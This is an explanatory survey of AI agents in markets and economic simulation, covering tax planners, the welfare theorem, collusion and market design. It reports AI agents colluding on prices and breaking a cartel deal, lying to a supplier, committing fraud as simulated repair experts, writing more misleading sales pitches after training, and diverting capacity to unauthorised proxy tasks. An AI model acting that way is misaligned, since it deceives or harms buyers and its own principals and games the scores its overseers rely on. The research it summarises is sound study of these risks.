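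In Karten and colleagues' simulation, workers elected the planner each tax year. In a group of three, two workers kept electing each other, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped or drifted depending on who had won.

### Would the results hold in a real economy?

A planner trained in a simulation can be wrong because it failed to find the best policy there, or because the simulated people don't behave like real ones. Zheng and colleagues checked for the first problem in 2021, using a simulated economy of 100 workers that was simple enough for the best tax schedule to be worked out from theory. The planner's schedule closely matched it. This is good evidence that the training method works, but the test doesn't show whether the workers behave like real taxpayers. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying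 their results to any real economy.

The workers could respond to taxes in ways that nobody had programmed. Some learned to avoid tax by earning a lot in one year and little in the next. If the rate is 40% on the first 100 coins and 20% above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 in tax, while one who earns nothing and then 200 pays 60. The planner still ranked above the other tax systems. But the workers couldn't emigrate, hide income or hire an accountant. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this ranking depends on the choice of welfare function and on people having no ways to respond beyond those simulated. A planner that optimises hard will tend to favour taxes that are easy to avoid in ways the simulator leaves out, much as an agent with incomplete instructions sacrifices whatever they omit.

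Mi and colleagues tested their simulator against data they hadn't used for training. The simulated spread of household consumption overlapped with the real one by 94.9%, but changes in individual households were much harder to predict. The typical error was 88% of the spread in actual changes for consumption and 94% for hours worked, where predicting the average change for every household would give 100%. The large error for hours matters because the planner's taxes raised GDP mainly by getting people to work more (13.3% more by 2025). The forecast also missed the fall in output in 2020. When they simulated a burst of government borrowing, output rose by 0.1%, whereas in a standard economic model it fell by 0.5%, and no real data exist to show which is right.

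Simulated people based on language models need separate checks, because they can sound human and still handle money very differently. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 of them in a simulated Nepalese town and tracked every rupee. They gave 20 randomly chosen agents a cash grant, and those agents spent 3 to 4% of it, compared with 20 to 50% for human households. A planner that tested cash grants in this town would therefore conclude that they do almost nothing for local businesses. When twelve times as many tourists arrived, businesses took in 4.6 times as much money, but wages hardly moved and almost no prices changed, partly because agents rarely used the tool for setting prices. Replacing the language model changed every measured outcome, so a planner could reach a different conclusion with another model.

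Much smaller changes can matter too. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had language models play a repeated game where players can cooperate or cheat. Reformatting the same description of a player changed one model's cooperation rate by 76 percentage points and another's by only 1. They argue that policy advice should have to pass the strictest tests of this kind, since people may mistake a simulated effect for a prediction. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations of this type and found that researchers had done too little to validate them. They add that language models may make validation harder, because it is difficult to see why a simulated person acted as it did.

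## Whether agents loyal to one person serve everyone

A planner needs a welfare function and a simulation in which people behave realistically. Developers could avoid needing either by making each AI agent loyal to its own principal and letting the market replace the planner. Ben's agent would look after Ben, Ana's would look after Ana, and the two agents would trade with each other.

The best support for this idea is the first welfare theorem. It guarantees that the outcome of a competitive market is Pareto efficient if:

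1. everyone buys and sells according to their true preferences;
2. nobody can move prices;
3. there are no externalities, meaning effects on people who aren't party to a trade;
4. buyers and sellers know what they are trading.

To prove this, suppose a market has settled and somebody proposes an allocation that would make Ben better off and nobody worse off. At the market's prices, Ben's new purchases must cost more than he has to spend, or he would already have chosen them. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as their current ones, because anyone who could get something equally good for less would have done so and spent the savings on something else they wanted. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the current one. But competing firms already produce whatever is worth most at those prices, so the economy can't produce the new allocation.

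If a condition fails, the proof no longer works, although the outcome may still happen to be efficient.

### An agent that is slightly wrong about its principal

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem for markets in which AI agents choose on people's behalf. One example is a purchasing agent that has learned its principal's preferences from noisy feedback. Let W(z) be the principal's welfare from option z, and U(z) the agent's estimate of it. The agent's error is

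D(z) = U(z) − W(z).

If the best affordable option is b and the agent picks a instead, then U(a) is at least as large as U(b). Replacing U with W + D gives a limit on the principal's loss:

W(b) − W(a) ≤ D(a) − D(b).

Suppose two laptops have the same price. Ben would get $160 of surplus from the quiet one and $130 from the noisy one, but his agent estimates $140 for the quiet one and $155 for the noisy one. It buys the noisy laptop, so he loses $30 of surplus. His loss cannot exceed the sum of the agent's two errors, $25 + $20 = $45. If Ben knew only that the agent's errors never exceed $25, he could still be sure of losing no more than $50. If the agent overrated every option by the same amount, including buying nothing, it would choose correctly and he would lose nothing.

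When an agent passes its task to another agent, their errors combine. The second agent might correct the first one's mistake or make it worse, so Ben can't judge the final purchase by checking only the agent he hired.

Small errors can make the whole market inefficient, even when supply equals demand. Suppose Ben's agent buys him an English keyboard and another shopper's agent buys her a French one at the same price, but each shopper wanted the other's keyboard. A swap would make both better off. Perrier shows that the theorem still holds with imperfect agents if audits, liability or other costs lead them to choose what their principals would have chosen. This is a demanding condition, since the agents' own goals differ slightly from their principals' goals.

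### Two sellers who can move the price

The theorem also assumes that each trader takes prices as given. This is reasonable for one shopper among millions, but not for a seller with a single competitor.

Suppose 100 buyers would each pay up to $12 for a product that costs $4 to supply. Two sellers can each charge $10 or $8. They share the buyers equally if their prices match, and otherwise the cheaper seller gets them all.

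| Prices | First seller's profit | Second seller's profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $10 | $300 | $300 | $200 | $800 |
| First charges $8, second $10 | $400 | $0 | $400 | $800 |
| Both charge $8 | $200 | $200 | $400 | $800 |

If the agents set prices only once, a loyal agent charges $8 whatever the other does, because it earns $400 instead of $300 if the other charges $10, and $200 instead of nothing if the other charges $8. Both sellers would prefer that they both charge $10, but their competition benefits buyers by lowering the price.

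The incentives change if the agents set prices repeatedly. Suppose each agent charges $10 until the other cuts its price, and $8 from then on. If a dollar in the next round is worth δ today, keeping to $10 is worth $300/(1 − δ), while cutting the price is worth $400 + $200δ/(1 − δ). Keeping to $10 pays at least as well if δ is ½ or more. A patient agent can therefore keep prices high out of loyalty to its own firm, without any agreement between the agents.

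*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a model of this kind to predict that high prices are harder to sustain when agents differ in patience. In the example, keeping the price at $10 would be worth $500 to an agent with δ = 0.4, and cutting it would be worth about $533, so the agent would cut the price however patient its rival was.

As with Ben's laptop, the price only divides the total between buyers and sellers. The total is $800 in every row, even though buyers lose $200 when sellers keep prices high. All three outcomes are Pareto efficient, since the theorem does not concern how traders divide the gains. But if 20 of the 100 buyers would pay no more than $9, a price of $10 would exclude them and reduce total surplus from $740 to $640.

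### Language models as pricing agents

Pricing algorithms can learn collusive strategies without communicating. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano and colleagues studied programs that learned by trial and error. When one program cut its price, its rivals punished it for a while, then the programs gradually returned to high prices.

Those programs needed long training, which made some economists doubt that firms would use them. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that language models need no such training. Two copies of GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each received past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate or retaliate.

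In this market the product cost 1.00 to supply. Firms that considered only the current round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would charge 1.92. Fish and colleagues tested two prompts, and the agents' prices settled above 1.47 under both. Prices averaged 1.69 when the prompt included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. They were higher when it instead included a warning against actions that undermine profitability, and the firms' combined profits then came close to a monopolist's.

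The agents' attempts to avoid price wars explain part of this. Fish and colleagues rewound their simulations and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, a small but clear effect. The rise was larger under the prompt that mentioned undercutting, probably because agents with the other prompt were already trying to avoid price wars.

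Fish and colleagues also told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should make collusion harder. Prices barely changed, and the agents wrote about price wars more often. When they repeated the experiment in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, using the prompt about profitability, prices averaged 1.79.

A shopkeeper who wanted to avoid collusion would have trouble predicting that their agent would collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, the answer was no. Collusion generally violates antitrust law only if the firms agreed to it, and here each firm has just asked its own agent for profits.

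*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the test to four firms and four cheap models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Each model did little or no reasoning before setting a price. The table gives averages over the last 50 of 200 rounds, with two theoretical benchmarks. Surplus and profits are in the same money units.

| Market | Average price | Consumer surplus | Sellers' profits | Total surplus |
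|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 1.33 | 1.020 | 0.326 | 1.346 |
| Monopoly benchmark | 2.05 | 0.360 | 0.804 | 1.164 |
| Four Claude sellers | 1.91 | 0.499 | 0.706 | 1.205 |
| Four Gemini sellers | 2.29 | 0.235 | 0.673 | 0.908 |
| Four DeepSeek sellers | 1.51 | 0.861 | 0.439 | 1.300 |
| Four GPT sellers | 2.62 | 0.290 | 0.255 | 0.545 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.978 | 0.335 | 1.313 |

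With four Claude sellers, buyers got about half the surplus they would have had under competition, while total surplus fell by only a tenth. Most of what buyers lost went to the sellers. GPT's prices drifted so high that many buyers left, and its sellers earned less than they would have by competing. In 4 of the 20 runs with four Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00, where Gemini always opened. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although it harmed buyers and earned each firm less than half the competitive profit.

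Mixing models doesn't reliably protect buyers. Across all the combinations, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than markets with one model. The market with one seller of each kind came closest to competition, but two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured 92% of the extra profit available from full collusion, more than either model did on its own. The results come from a single prompt and each company's lowest-tier models, so they may not predict how stronger models would price.

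The evidence from German petrol stations also suggests that the effect of pricing software on margins depends on whether rivals use it too. Lee cites a study by Assad and colleagues, which found that in places with only two competing stations, margins rose after both adopted the software but not when only one did.

Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a simulated vending business, run by the testing company Andon Labs, in which three models could exchange emails under pseudonyms. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell drinks for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 when the others agreed. This saved buyers a cent and left the rivals that kept to the agreement with the higher price.

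### People outside the deal

Suppose Ben's agent books tables at three restaurants so that he can decide where to eat at the last minute, then cancels two. Having the choice is worth $5 to him. If each cancelled table stays empty, and the diners turned away from it would have gained $20, Ben is $5 better off and those diners are $40 worse off in total. A person might find three bookings too much trouble, but an agent can make them for every meal.

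Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish two kinds of alignment. A system is directly aligned if its goals match those of its operator, the person or organisation that controls it. It is socially aligned if its goals match society's, taking into account everybody it affects. The booking agent is directly but not socially aligned.

Their examples show why the difference matters when fixing a system. In one, a developer wants to screen job applications without racial bias and removes race from the data. The system infers race from names, addresses and schools, so its decisions are still biased. This is a failure of direct alignment, and the developer has every reason to correct it. In the other, the operator of a social network learns that its recommendation system increases political polarisation, but changes nothing because the system keeps users engaged as intended.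 Making that system follow its operator's wishes more closely wouldn't reduce polarisation.

Some harms to other people don't undermine the theorem. If Ana's agent outbids Ben's for a laptop, Ben loses the chance to buy it, but the price reflects what he was willing to pay. The diners' loss is different because Ben's agent paid nothing for the tables it held. Collusion makes buyers pay more, but they are parties to the sale, so it isn't an externality in this sense either. Social alignment requires more than the absence of externalities because it also covers harm to an agent's own trading partners.

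Perrier adds an externality that affects customers' preferences. A company might sell a cheap service and also use AI to influence what its customers want or believe. If the company makes a customer want something that is bad for her, her purchases will satisfy her new preferences, and the price of the service won't include the harm. The theorem takes preferences as given, so it can't be used to show that such a market serves her well.

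Korinek and Balwit regard perfect social alignment as an unreachable ideal. In practice, society can rank only some outcomes against each other, so developers have to work with a partial ranking.

### Services that buyers can't judge

A driver whose car won't start often can't tell which repair it needs, or even afterwards which one the garage did. Economists call services like car repair, medical treatment and legal advice credence goods. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated a credence goods market with GPT-5.1 playing four experts and four customers.

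Each customer has a minor or a major problem, with equal probability, and solving it is worth $10 to the customer. The minor treatment costs the expert $2 and solves only minor problems. The major treatment costs $6 and solves both. Experts know which problem a customer has, and in the basic version they may give either treatment and charge for either. A customer who stays away gets $1.60.

An honest expert creates an average surplus of

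½ × (10 − 2) + ½ × (10 − 6) = $6.

The most profitable fraud is always to give the minor treatment and charge the major price, p. Half the problems then remain unsolved, and the average surplus is

½ × (10 − 2) + ½ × (0 − 2) = $3.

Even a visit to a cheat therefore creates more total value than staying away. But the customer gets only 5 − p on average, so she does better by visiting only if p is below $3.40.

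Standard theory predicts that, even when every agent is loyal and makes no mistakes, self-interested experts will compete the price down to $3 and cheat everyone. Customers will know this and come anyway, because they get $2 on average by coming and $1.60 by staying away. Total surplus will be $12 per round, half of the possible $24.

The simulated agents behaved differently. When customers and experts met only once, customers avoided self-interested experts altogether. Other markets ran for 16 rounds, and in some of these, customers could recognise experts they had used before. Over the 16 rounds, prices fell, and by the fourth round almost all customers were buying, but the experts went on cheating almost without exception.

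| 16 rounds, self-interested experts | Customers' income | Experts' income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stays away | $102 | $0 | $102 |
| Customers recognise experts | $55 | $100 | $155 |
| Customers can't recognise experts | $160 | $84 | $244 |

Trade raised total income by about half in the markets with recognisable experts, but customers earned little more than half of what they would have had by staying away. The customers' agents responded to low prices and didn't consider what the experts had an incentive to do.

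The last row shows customers doing worse when they could recognise experts, but this may be due to chance in the problems they drew. The average price was $3.95 when experts were anonymous and $4.11 when they weren't, both above the $3.40 at which a cheated customer breaks even. Because experts under-treated every major problem, customers could have earned $160 only if about 70% of the problems in those markets were minor. It is safer to conclude that customers could expect to be worse off for visiting these experts in both cases.

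Human experts cheated less often in an earlier experiment with the same basic design. They gave too little treatment for 73% of major problems when customers couldn't recognise them, compared with 100% for the self-interested AI experts. GPT-5.1 cheated at similar rates when Erlei and Meub gave it no objective and when they told it to be selfish, so the instruction isn't the only cause.

### Failures of control and failures of cooperation

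People in these markets lose out when agents serve their own principals badly, or when agents serve their principals well but produce a poor result together. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, call the first a failure of control and the second a failure of cooperation. Either can result from conflicting goals or from a lack of ability.

In the example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a coast road. The cars' scores reflect speed and comfort, with a penalty for congestion if both take the same road. The passengers have different tastes. Each cell gives the score for the first car or passenger, then the score for the second.

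| Roads | Cars' scores | Passengers' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the motorway | 3, 3 | 2, 3 |
| First motorway, second coast | 6, 2 | 3, 3 |
| First coast, second motorway | 2, 6 | 4, 6 |
| Both take the coast road | 0, 0 | 3, 0 |

Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get 5 points in total. The first passenger would have preferred the coast. If that car had followed its passenger's wishes, the passengers would have got 10 points in total, so loyalty would fix this failure of control.

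Even if the passengers want exactly what the cars want, loyal cars still both take the motorway, for 6 points in total, when separate roads would give 8. If the points were dollars, the passenger on the motorway could pay the other $2, and each would end up with $4 instead of $3. Greater loyalty can't bring this about, because the cars are already perfectly loyal. They would need a way to make and keep a deal.

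Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly loyal and individually capable agents can lose almost everything in this way. Suppose two agents each earn $100 for their principals if both cooperate and $1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it earns $101 and the other earns nothing. Each agent earns $1 more by cheating, whatever the other does, so both cheat and their principals get $2 in total instead of $200.

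However, more cooperation isn't always better for everyone. Two sellers who keep their prices at $10 solve their own cooperation problem and earn $300 each instead of $200. This is a success if only the sellers count as principals, but at best a transfer from buyers to sellers if the buyers count too.

The distinction also helps diagnose the other experiments. GPT's drifting prices were a failure of control because they lost its own firms money. The purchases that customers' agents made in the expert market were also a failure of control, because they left the customers worse off than staying out of the market would have. The experts' fraud was not a failure of control, since it earned their principals more.

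### What loyalty can achieve

In a market for something like printer cables, loyal agents are necessary and almost sufficient for serving people well. Many sellers offer the same product, the buyer can check that it works, and the purchase has little effect on anyone else. If the agents also know what their principals need, the theorem's conditions roughly hold, and the result should be close to Pareto efficient.

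A version of the argument also holds in less competitive markets. Sourbut and colleagues show that the outcome is Pareto efficient for the principals if every agent shares its principal's preferences, is fully capable on its own, and can cooperate fully with the others. The outcome need not maximize total welfare, because the agents may weight the principals differently than a social welfare function would. The result also covers only people who have an agent in the game, so it excludes the diners who were turned away because of Ben's cancelled bookings.

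When a condition fails, making agents more loyal can lower the total. When Erlei and Meub told the experts to maximise the joint income of expert and customer instead of their own, fraud nearly disappeared and total income rose to around $345. But the experts lost about $60 over the 16 rounds, so no business would want such an agent. Businesses would choose experts loyal to them, and even customers' agents that made no mistakes could not get an honest repair from those experts.

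## Changing the agents or changing the market's rules

Erlei and Meub almost eliminated fraud in their expert market by giving the experts a different goal, but the experts earned less as a result. A marketplace could instead leave the experts selfish and make them refund any customer whose problem remains unsolved. An honest expert who charges p for every visit spends $4 on treatment on average and earns p − 4. An expert who always gives the $2 treatment has to refund half the customers and earns p/2 − 2, which is half as much. Honesty is therefore more profitable at any price above $4. The rule works only if somebody can check whether the treatment solved the problem.

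### How cooperative models are to begin with

Anyone who wants to change an agent's goals needs to know how it behaves without the change. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o several games that 112 people had played in an earlier experiment. In one, the first player cooperates or defects, and the second player sees that choice before making their own. Each player gets R points if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the other gets S, where T > R > P > S.

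Across six versions of this game, people cooperated on the first move 30% of the time and GPT-4o did so 97% of the time. People's rate ranged from 18% to 43% depending on the payoffs, while GPT-4o's never fell below 94%.

In the version with T = 90, R = 45, P = 15 and S = 10, people cooperated 15% of the time after the first player cooperated and 10% of the time after the first player defected. Against them, cooperating first earns an average of 0.15 × 45 + 0.85 × 10 = 15.25 points, and defecting first earns 0.10 × 90 + 0.90 × 15 = 22.5. GPT-4o predicted much more cooperation from the other player, but defecting would still earn more under its predictions, by 39 points to 32.

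By contrast, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, which reason before they answer, hardly cooperated at all. Describing GPT-4o in its prompt as selfish or as moral made little difference, and it cooperated at high rates under both descriptions.

### Training an agent on a utility function

Lu and colleagues therefore changed the model itself, by training GPT-4o further on solved examples. Let π(x, y) be the agent's own expected payoff when it follows strategy x and the other player follows y, with an equal chance of moving first or second. If ŷ is what the agent expects others to do, the two utility functions are

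self-interested: U = π(x, ŷ)

moral: U = (1 − κ) × π(x, ŷ) + κ × π(x, x).

The last term is what the agent would earn if everyone acted as it does. Lu and colleagues set its weight, κ, to one half.

One training example has payoffs of 90, 81, 38 and 34. Given how people usually play, self-interested and moral agents both do best by cooperating when they move first. If the other player has already cooperated, the self-interested agent defects to get 90 instead of 81. The moral agent cooperates in return, which lowers its expected payoff from 51.2 to 49.7. But everyone would get 81 if they all did the same, while they would average only 62 if they all cooperated when moving first and defected when moving second. The moral utility is 65.3 for returning cooperation and 56.6 for defecting.

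Each type of agent learned from 400 such examples.

| | People | GPT-4o | Self-interested agent | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Returns cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Accepts an unequal split in a different game | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The moral agent always returned cooperation in five of the six versions, but only 32% of the time in the version with payoffs of 90, 45, 15 and 10. This fits its utility function, which can favor exploitation. In that version, everyone gets 45 if everyone cooperates, but they average 50 if everyone exploits a cooperative first player.

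The training carried over poorly to the other game, in which one player proposes a split and both get 10 points if the other player rejects it. Both utility functions favour accepting an offer of 15 points over rejecting it for 10, but the untrained model accepted that offer 54% of the time, the moral agent 2% and the self-interested agent never. The self-interested agent also cooperated on every first move, even when its own predictions favoured defecting. Lu and colleagues suspect that the training examples contained too many games in which cooperating first was the best choice.

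### Why the moral agents charged less

Lu and colleagues also had pairs of identical agents set prices in the market Fish and colleagues used, where the competitive price is 1.47 and a monopolist would charge about 1.92. The consumer surplus in the table comes from applying the market's demand formula to each average price, and is about 72 at the competitive price.

| Sellers | Price, prompt about long-run profit | Consumer surplus | Price, prompt about undercutting | Consumer surplus |
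|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 39 | 1.53 | 66 |
| Self-interested | 1.73 | 49 | 1.48 | 71 |
| Moral | 1.64 | 56 | 1.44 | 75 |

Buyers did best with moral sellers under both prompts. Lu and colleagues consider this consistent with the moral utility function, but the function gives sellers a reason to charge more, because it counts only the agent's own payoff. "Everyone" in this game means the two sellers, who earn most when both charge a high price.

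In the earlier example with two sellers, cutting the price from $10 to $8 raises a self-interested seller's profit from $300 to $400. A moral seller values the cut at 400 − 200κ, because both sellers would earn only $200 if both made it. If κ is above one half, the moral seller keeps the price at $10, so the lower prices in the experiment must have another cause. Training on the self-interested function also lowered prices, and each pairing had only about three runs.

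The seller's instructions affected prices at least as much as the training did. Moral agents with the profit prompt charged more than untrained ones with the undercutting prompt. A firm that has to use a moral agent could therefore recover much of the higher price by rewriting the prompt. A utility function that included buyers' payoffs would give the agent a reason to charge less, but few sellers would choose it.

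### Generous agents and persuasive ones

An agent that is too accommodating can be bad for its owner. Employees at Anthropic talked the agent running their office shop, Claude Sonnet 3.7, into giving them numerous discount codes, which they used to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave away items ranging from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. When an employee questioned a 25% staff discount in a shop where 99% of customers were staff, the agent said it planned to drop the codes, then offered them again within days. Poor judgement also played a part, since the agent passed up $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online.

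Anthropic suspects that training as a helpful assistant made the model too willing to grant requests, and suggests that developers could train business agents with rewards for sound decisions. The effect of such training would depend largely on what the reward measures. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models to write sales pitches for electronics. A model wrote two pitches for each product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the winning pitch. In a second version of the training, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments.

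| Model and training | Wins against its untrained version | Misleading pitches before | Misleading pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, with comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, with comments | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |

The paper's abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training. The increases in deception amount to one to five more misleading pitches per thousand. Qwen's pitches also became more misleading with hardly any gain in sales, so deception may not have caused the sales gains. The gain in persuasion does seem real, since people preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. Worryingly, the models became more misleading even though they were instructed to be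 truthful, and a company that tracked only sales would not have noticed.

Newer evidence comes from Andon Labs' vending simulation, which uses much stronger models. The models also have to deal with adversarial suppliers, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In the simulation's Arena mode, several agents run competing machines at the same location. Futurism reports that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel in this mode.

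Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that this later model performed worse but showed none of the deception seen in earlier Claude models and formed fewer price cartels. But Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the next model lied to a supplier about a competing quote and was the only one of three models in the Arena to start price collusion. In the contest where GPT-5.6 Sol broke its own price agreement, Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times.

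A firm that picks agents by their final balance has little reason to choose the best-behaved one. But these results don't show how much money an agent loses by being honest. Opus 4.8 also did worse on a separate Andon Labs test, so its lower balance may be partly due to weaker ability.

### Changing what pays

In economics, a mechanism is a set of rules that turns people's messages or bids into trades and prices. A mechanism is incentive compatible if participants do best by behaving as its designer intends, for example by reporting their values truthfully. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) applies this idea to AI training by treating a reward that agents game as a mechanism that isn't incentive compatible. A sales reward that favours misleading pitches, for example, has the same fault as a market that favours cheating.

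Inverso, Tuosto and Žunić (2026), in *Fundamental Market Design as a Layer of AI-Agent Alignment*, argue that even the procedure for matching buyers with sellers affects alignment. Many financial exchanges process orders one at a time, as they arrive. If a seller is offering a share at $20 when news makes it worth $21, the seller's agent rushes to cancel while other agents rush to buy, and the fastest one gets the $1 difference. Owners then spend money to make their agents a millisecond faster, which benefits nobody else.

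A frequent batch auction collects the orders that arrive during a short interval and matches them at one price. A cancellation made at any time in the interval takes effect, and buyers who still want the share must compete on price. Selfish agents gain much less from racing under this rule. Inverso and colleagues accept that batching makes prices adjust less continuously, and they report no experiments.

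*The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested batching in simulated markets where traders bet on when organisations would release datasets. With simple programmed traders, batching turned the slow traders' average loss of 3.4 units into a gain of 9.2. When Claude models read the news for the traders, batching still raised the score Chen and colleagues chose for the market as a whole, but it no longer protected the slow traders. They ran only six markets with Claude and 40 with the simpler programs. Even so, a marketplace should test a rule on the agents that will use it.

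The rule for paying the market's monitor, which gathered evidence for the traders, also affected how much a better agent was worth. When the market paid the monitor only for new evidence, people with the stronger Claude model earned 12.5 units more than people with the weaker one. When the market paid for every report, the monitor kept repeating old evidence, the market settled more bets wrongly, and the stronger model's advantage fell to 2.9 units.

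Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have proposed larger changes, such as giving every user's agent the same budget of a special currency to bid for scarce resources. If Ana and Ben each had 100 tokens, their bids would show how much each wanted the laptop compared with other things, and Ben's greater wealth wouldn't help him. It would help him again if he could buy tokens with dollars, so the researchers pay close attention to how open such an economy should be to the ordinary one. Equal budgets also don't help a user whose agent bids badly.

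Rules can also charge people for the harm their agents do to outsiders. If Ben forfeited a $20 deposit for each restaurant table his agent cancelled, booking three and cancelling two would lose him $35 instead of gaining him $5. In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) studies payments instead of penalties. Someone affected by an agent's actions tries different payments to learn how much it takes to change those actions, then pays the agent to do whatever is best for the two of them together. If the agent learns from experience and explores enough, the average welfare loss per round shrinks towards zero.

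### A limit on what rules can do

Two selfish agents that each hide their principal's value will sometimes miss a good deal, and no rule can fully prevent this. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mechanism for trade between two parties with private information can be efficient, voluntary and free of outside subsidy all at once. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) draws the practical lesson that a designer has to decide which of these properties to relax. The theorem assumes that:

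1. one buyer and one seller are trading one indivisible item, and each cares only about the item and the expected amount of money;
2. each knows only their own value, and the two values are independent and can fall anywhere within continuous ranges;
3. the ranges overlap, so trade may or may not be worthwhile.

Suppose Ben's value and the seller's cost are each equally likely to be any amount from $200 to $400. In this case, Ben's value is $320 and the seller's cost is $280. One way to get both to tell the truth is to charge Ben the seller's reported cost and pay the seller Ben's reported value. Neither can then get a better price by lying, because each person's own report affects only whether they trade. But Ben pays $280 and the seller receives $320, so somebody else has to provide the other $40. Over all possible values and costs, this subsidy averages about $33 per meeting, and no other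 efficient and voluntary mechanism could work with a smaller average subsidy.

Without a subsidy, the best possible mechanism in this example lets the two trade only when Ben's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least $50. It captures 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible gains. Ben and the seller don't trade, because their values differ by only $40.

The limit disappears if both sides already know that trade is worthwhile. If Ben's value is certainly above $240 and the seller's cost certainly below it, a fixed price of $240 works. The loss also shrinks in markets with many buyers and sellers, because each has less influence on the price.

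The theorem would not apply if the agents were changed so that they never lied, because it covers only traders that would lie when they gain by it. Two agents that always reported honestly could trade whenever there was a gain and split it equally. But if only the seller's agent is honest, Ben does better with a dishonest one. Owners would accept honest agents more readily if each could verify that the other side's agent was honest too.

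### When an agent works for its own score

Market prices may also restrain an agent that pursues something its owner never asked for. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models firms that each have AI capacity A. A firm's agent diverts an amount b to an unauthorised task, such as passing tests without doing the intended work. It leaves A − b for useful work and chooses b to maximise

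m(X) × Π(A − b) + f(b).

Π is the firm's profit and f(b) is the proxy score that the agent gets from the unauthorised task, which rises more slowly as b grows. X is the total diversion by all agents. The more they divert, the higher the probability q of a loss that hits every firm, for instance because a failure spreads through shared systems. People then keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so the share of profit that firms expect to keep is

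m(X) = 1 − q(X) + ρ × q(X).

Falling wages limit the diversion. If agents divert more, firms want fewer workers to go with the useful AI that remains, and because the number of workers is fixed, wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable, which gives agents less reason to divert because their objective also includes profit.

The shared risk works against this because a common loss reduces profit without changing the agent's proxy score. An agent that expects others to divert therefore has more reason to divert too. In one of Pinter's examples, the economy can settle in either of two states. The figures below follow from that example's equations.

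| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Probability of a common loss | 14% | 99% |
| Share of profit that firms expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Profit from one more unit of useful work | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| The same, after allowing for the expected loss | 0.18 | 0.02 |

In the bad state, useful work is about five times as profitable at the margin, so wages give agents an incentive to return to useful work. The incentive is too weak because firms expect to lose nearly all of that profit. A third equilibrium, with 35% diverted, is unstable because if agents expect slightly more or less diversion, their responses move diversion further from 35%.

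This example assumes that people keep only 1% of their income after a common loss. Pinter asked four AI models for more plausible figures. The central estimates in all twelve answers gave a single equilibrium, with 1% to 7% of capacity diverted. These estimates are opinions rather than measurements, and the models also had to guess the level of diversion without shared risk.

### Why firms may install too much AI

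An owner deciding how much capacity to install takes wages and the shared risk as given, although all the owners together affect both. At the capacity that firms choose for themselves, the effect on human welfare of every firm adding a little more is

β(k₀ − μ) + β(k − k₀) + β × q′(X) × x × log ρ.

Here β is the weight on the future, and μ is the return an owner expects from one more unit, as a share of output. When every firm adds a unit, output rises by the proportion k₀ if the risk stays the same and by k if it adjusts. Each unit adds x to diversion, and q′(X) is how fast the risk rises with diversion.

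The first term is a price effect. When all firms expand, wages rise, useful AI becomes less profitable at the margin, and agents divert more of the new capacity than any single owner expects. The second is an incentive effect, because a higher risk of loss makes useful work less attractive to agents. The third is the direct harm from making the loss more likely, and it is negative because log ρ is negative when ρ is below 1.

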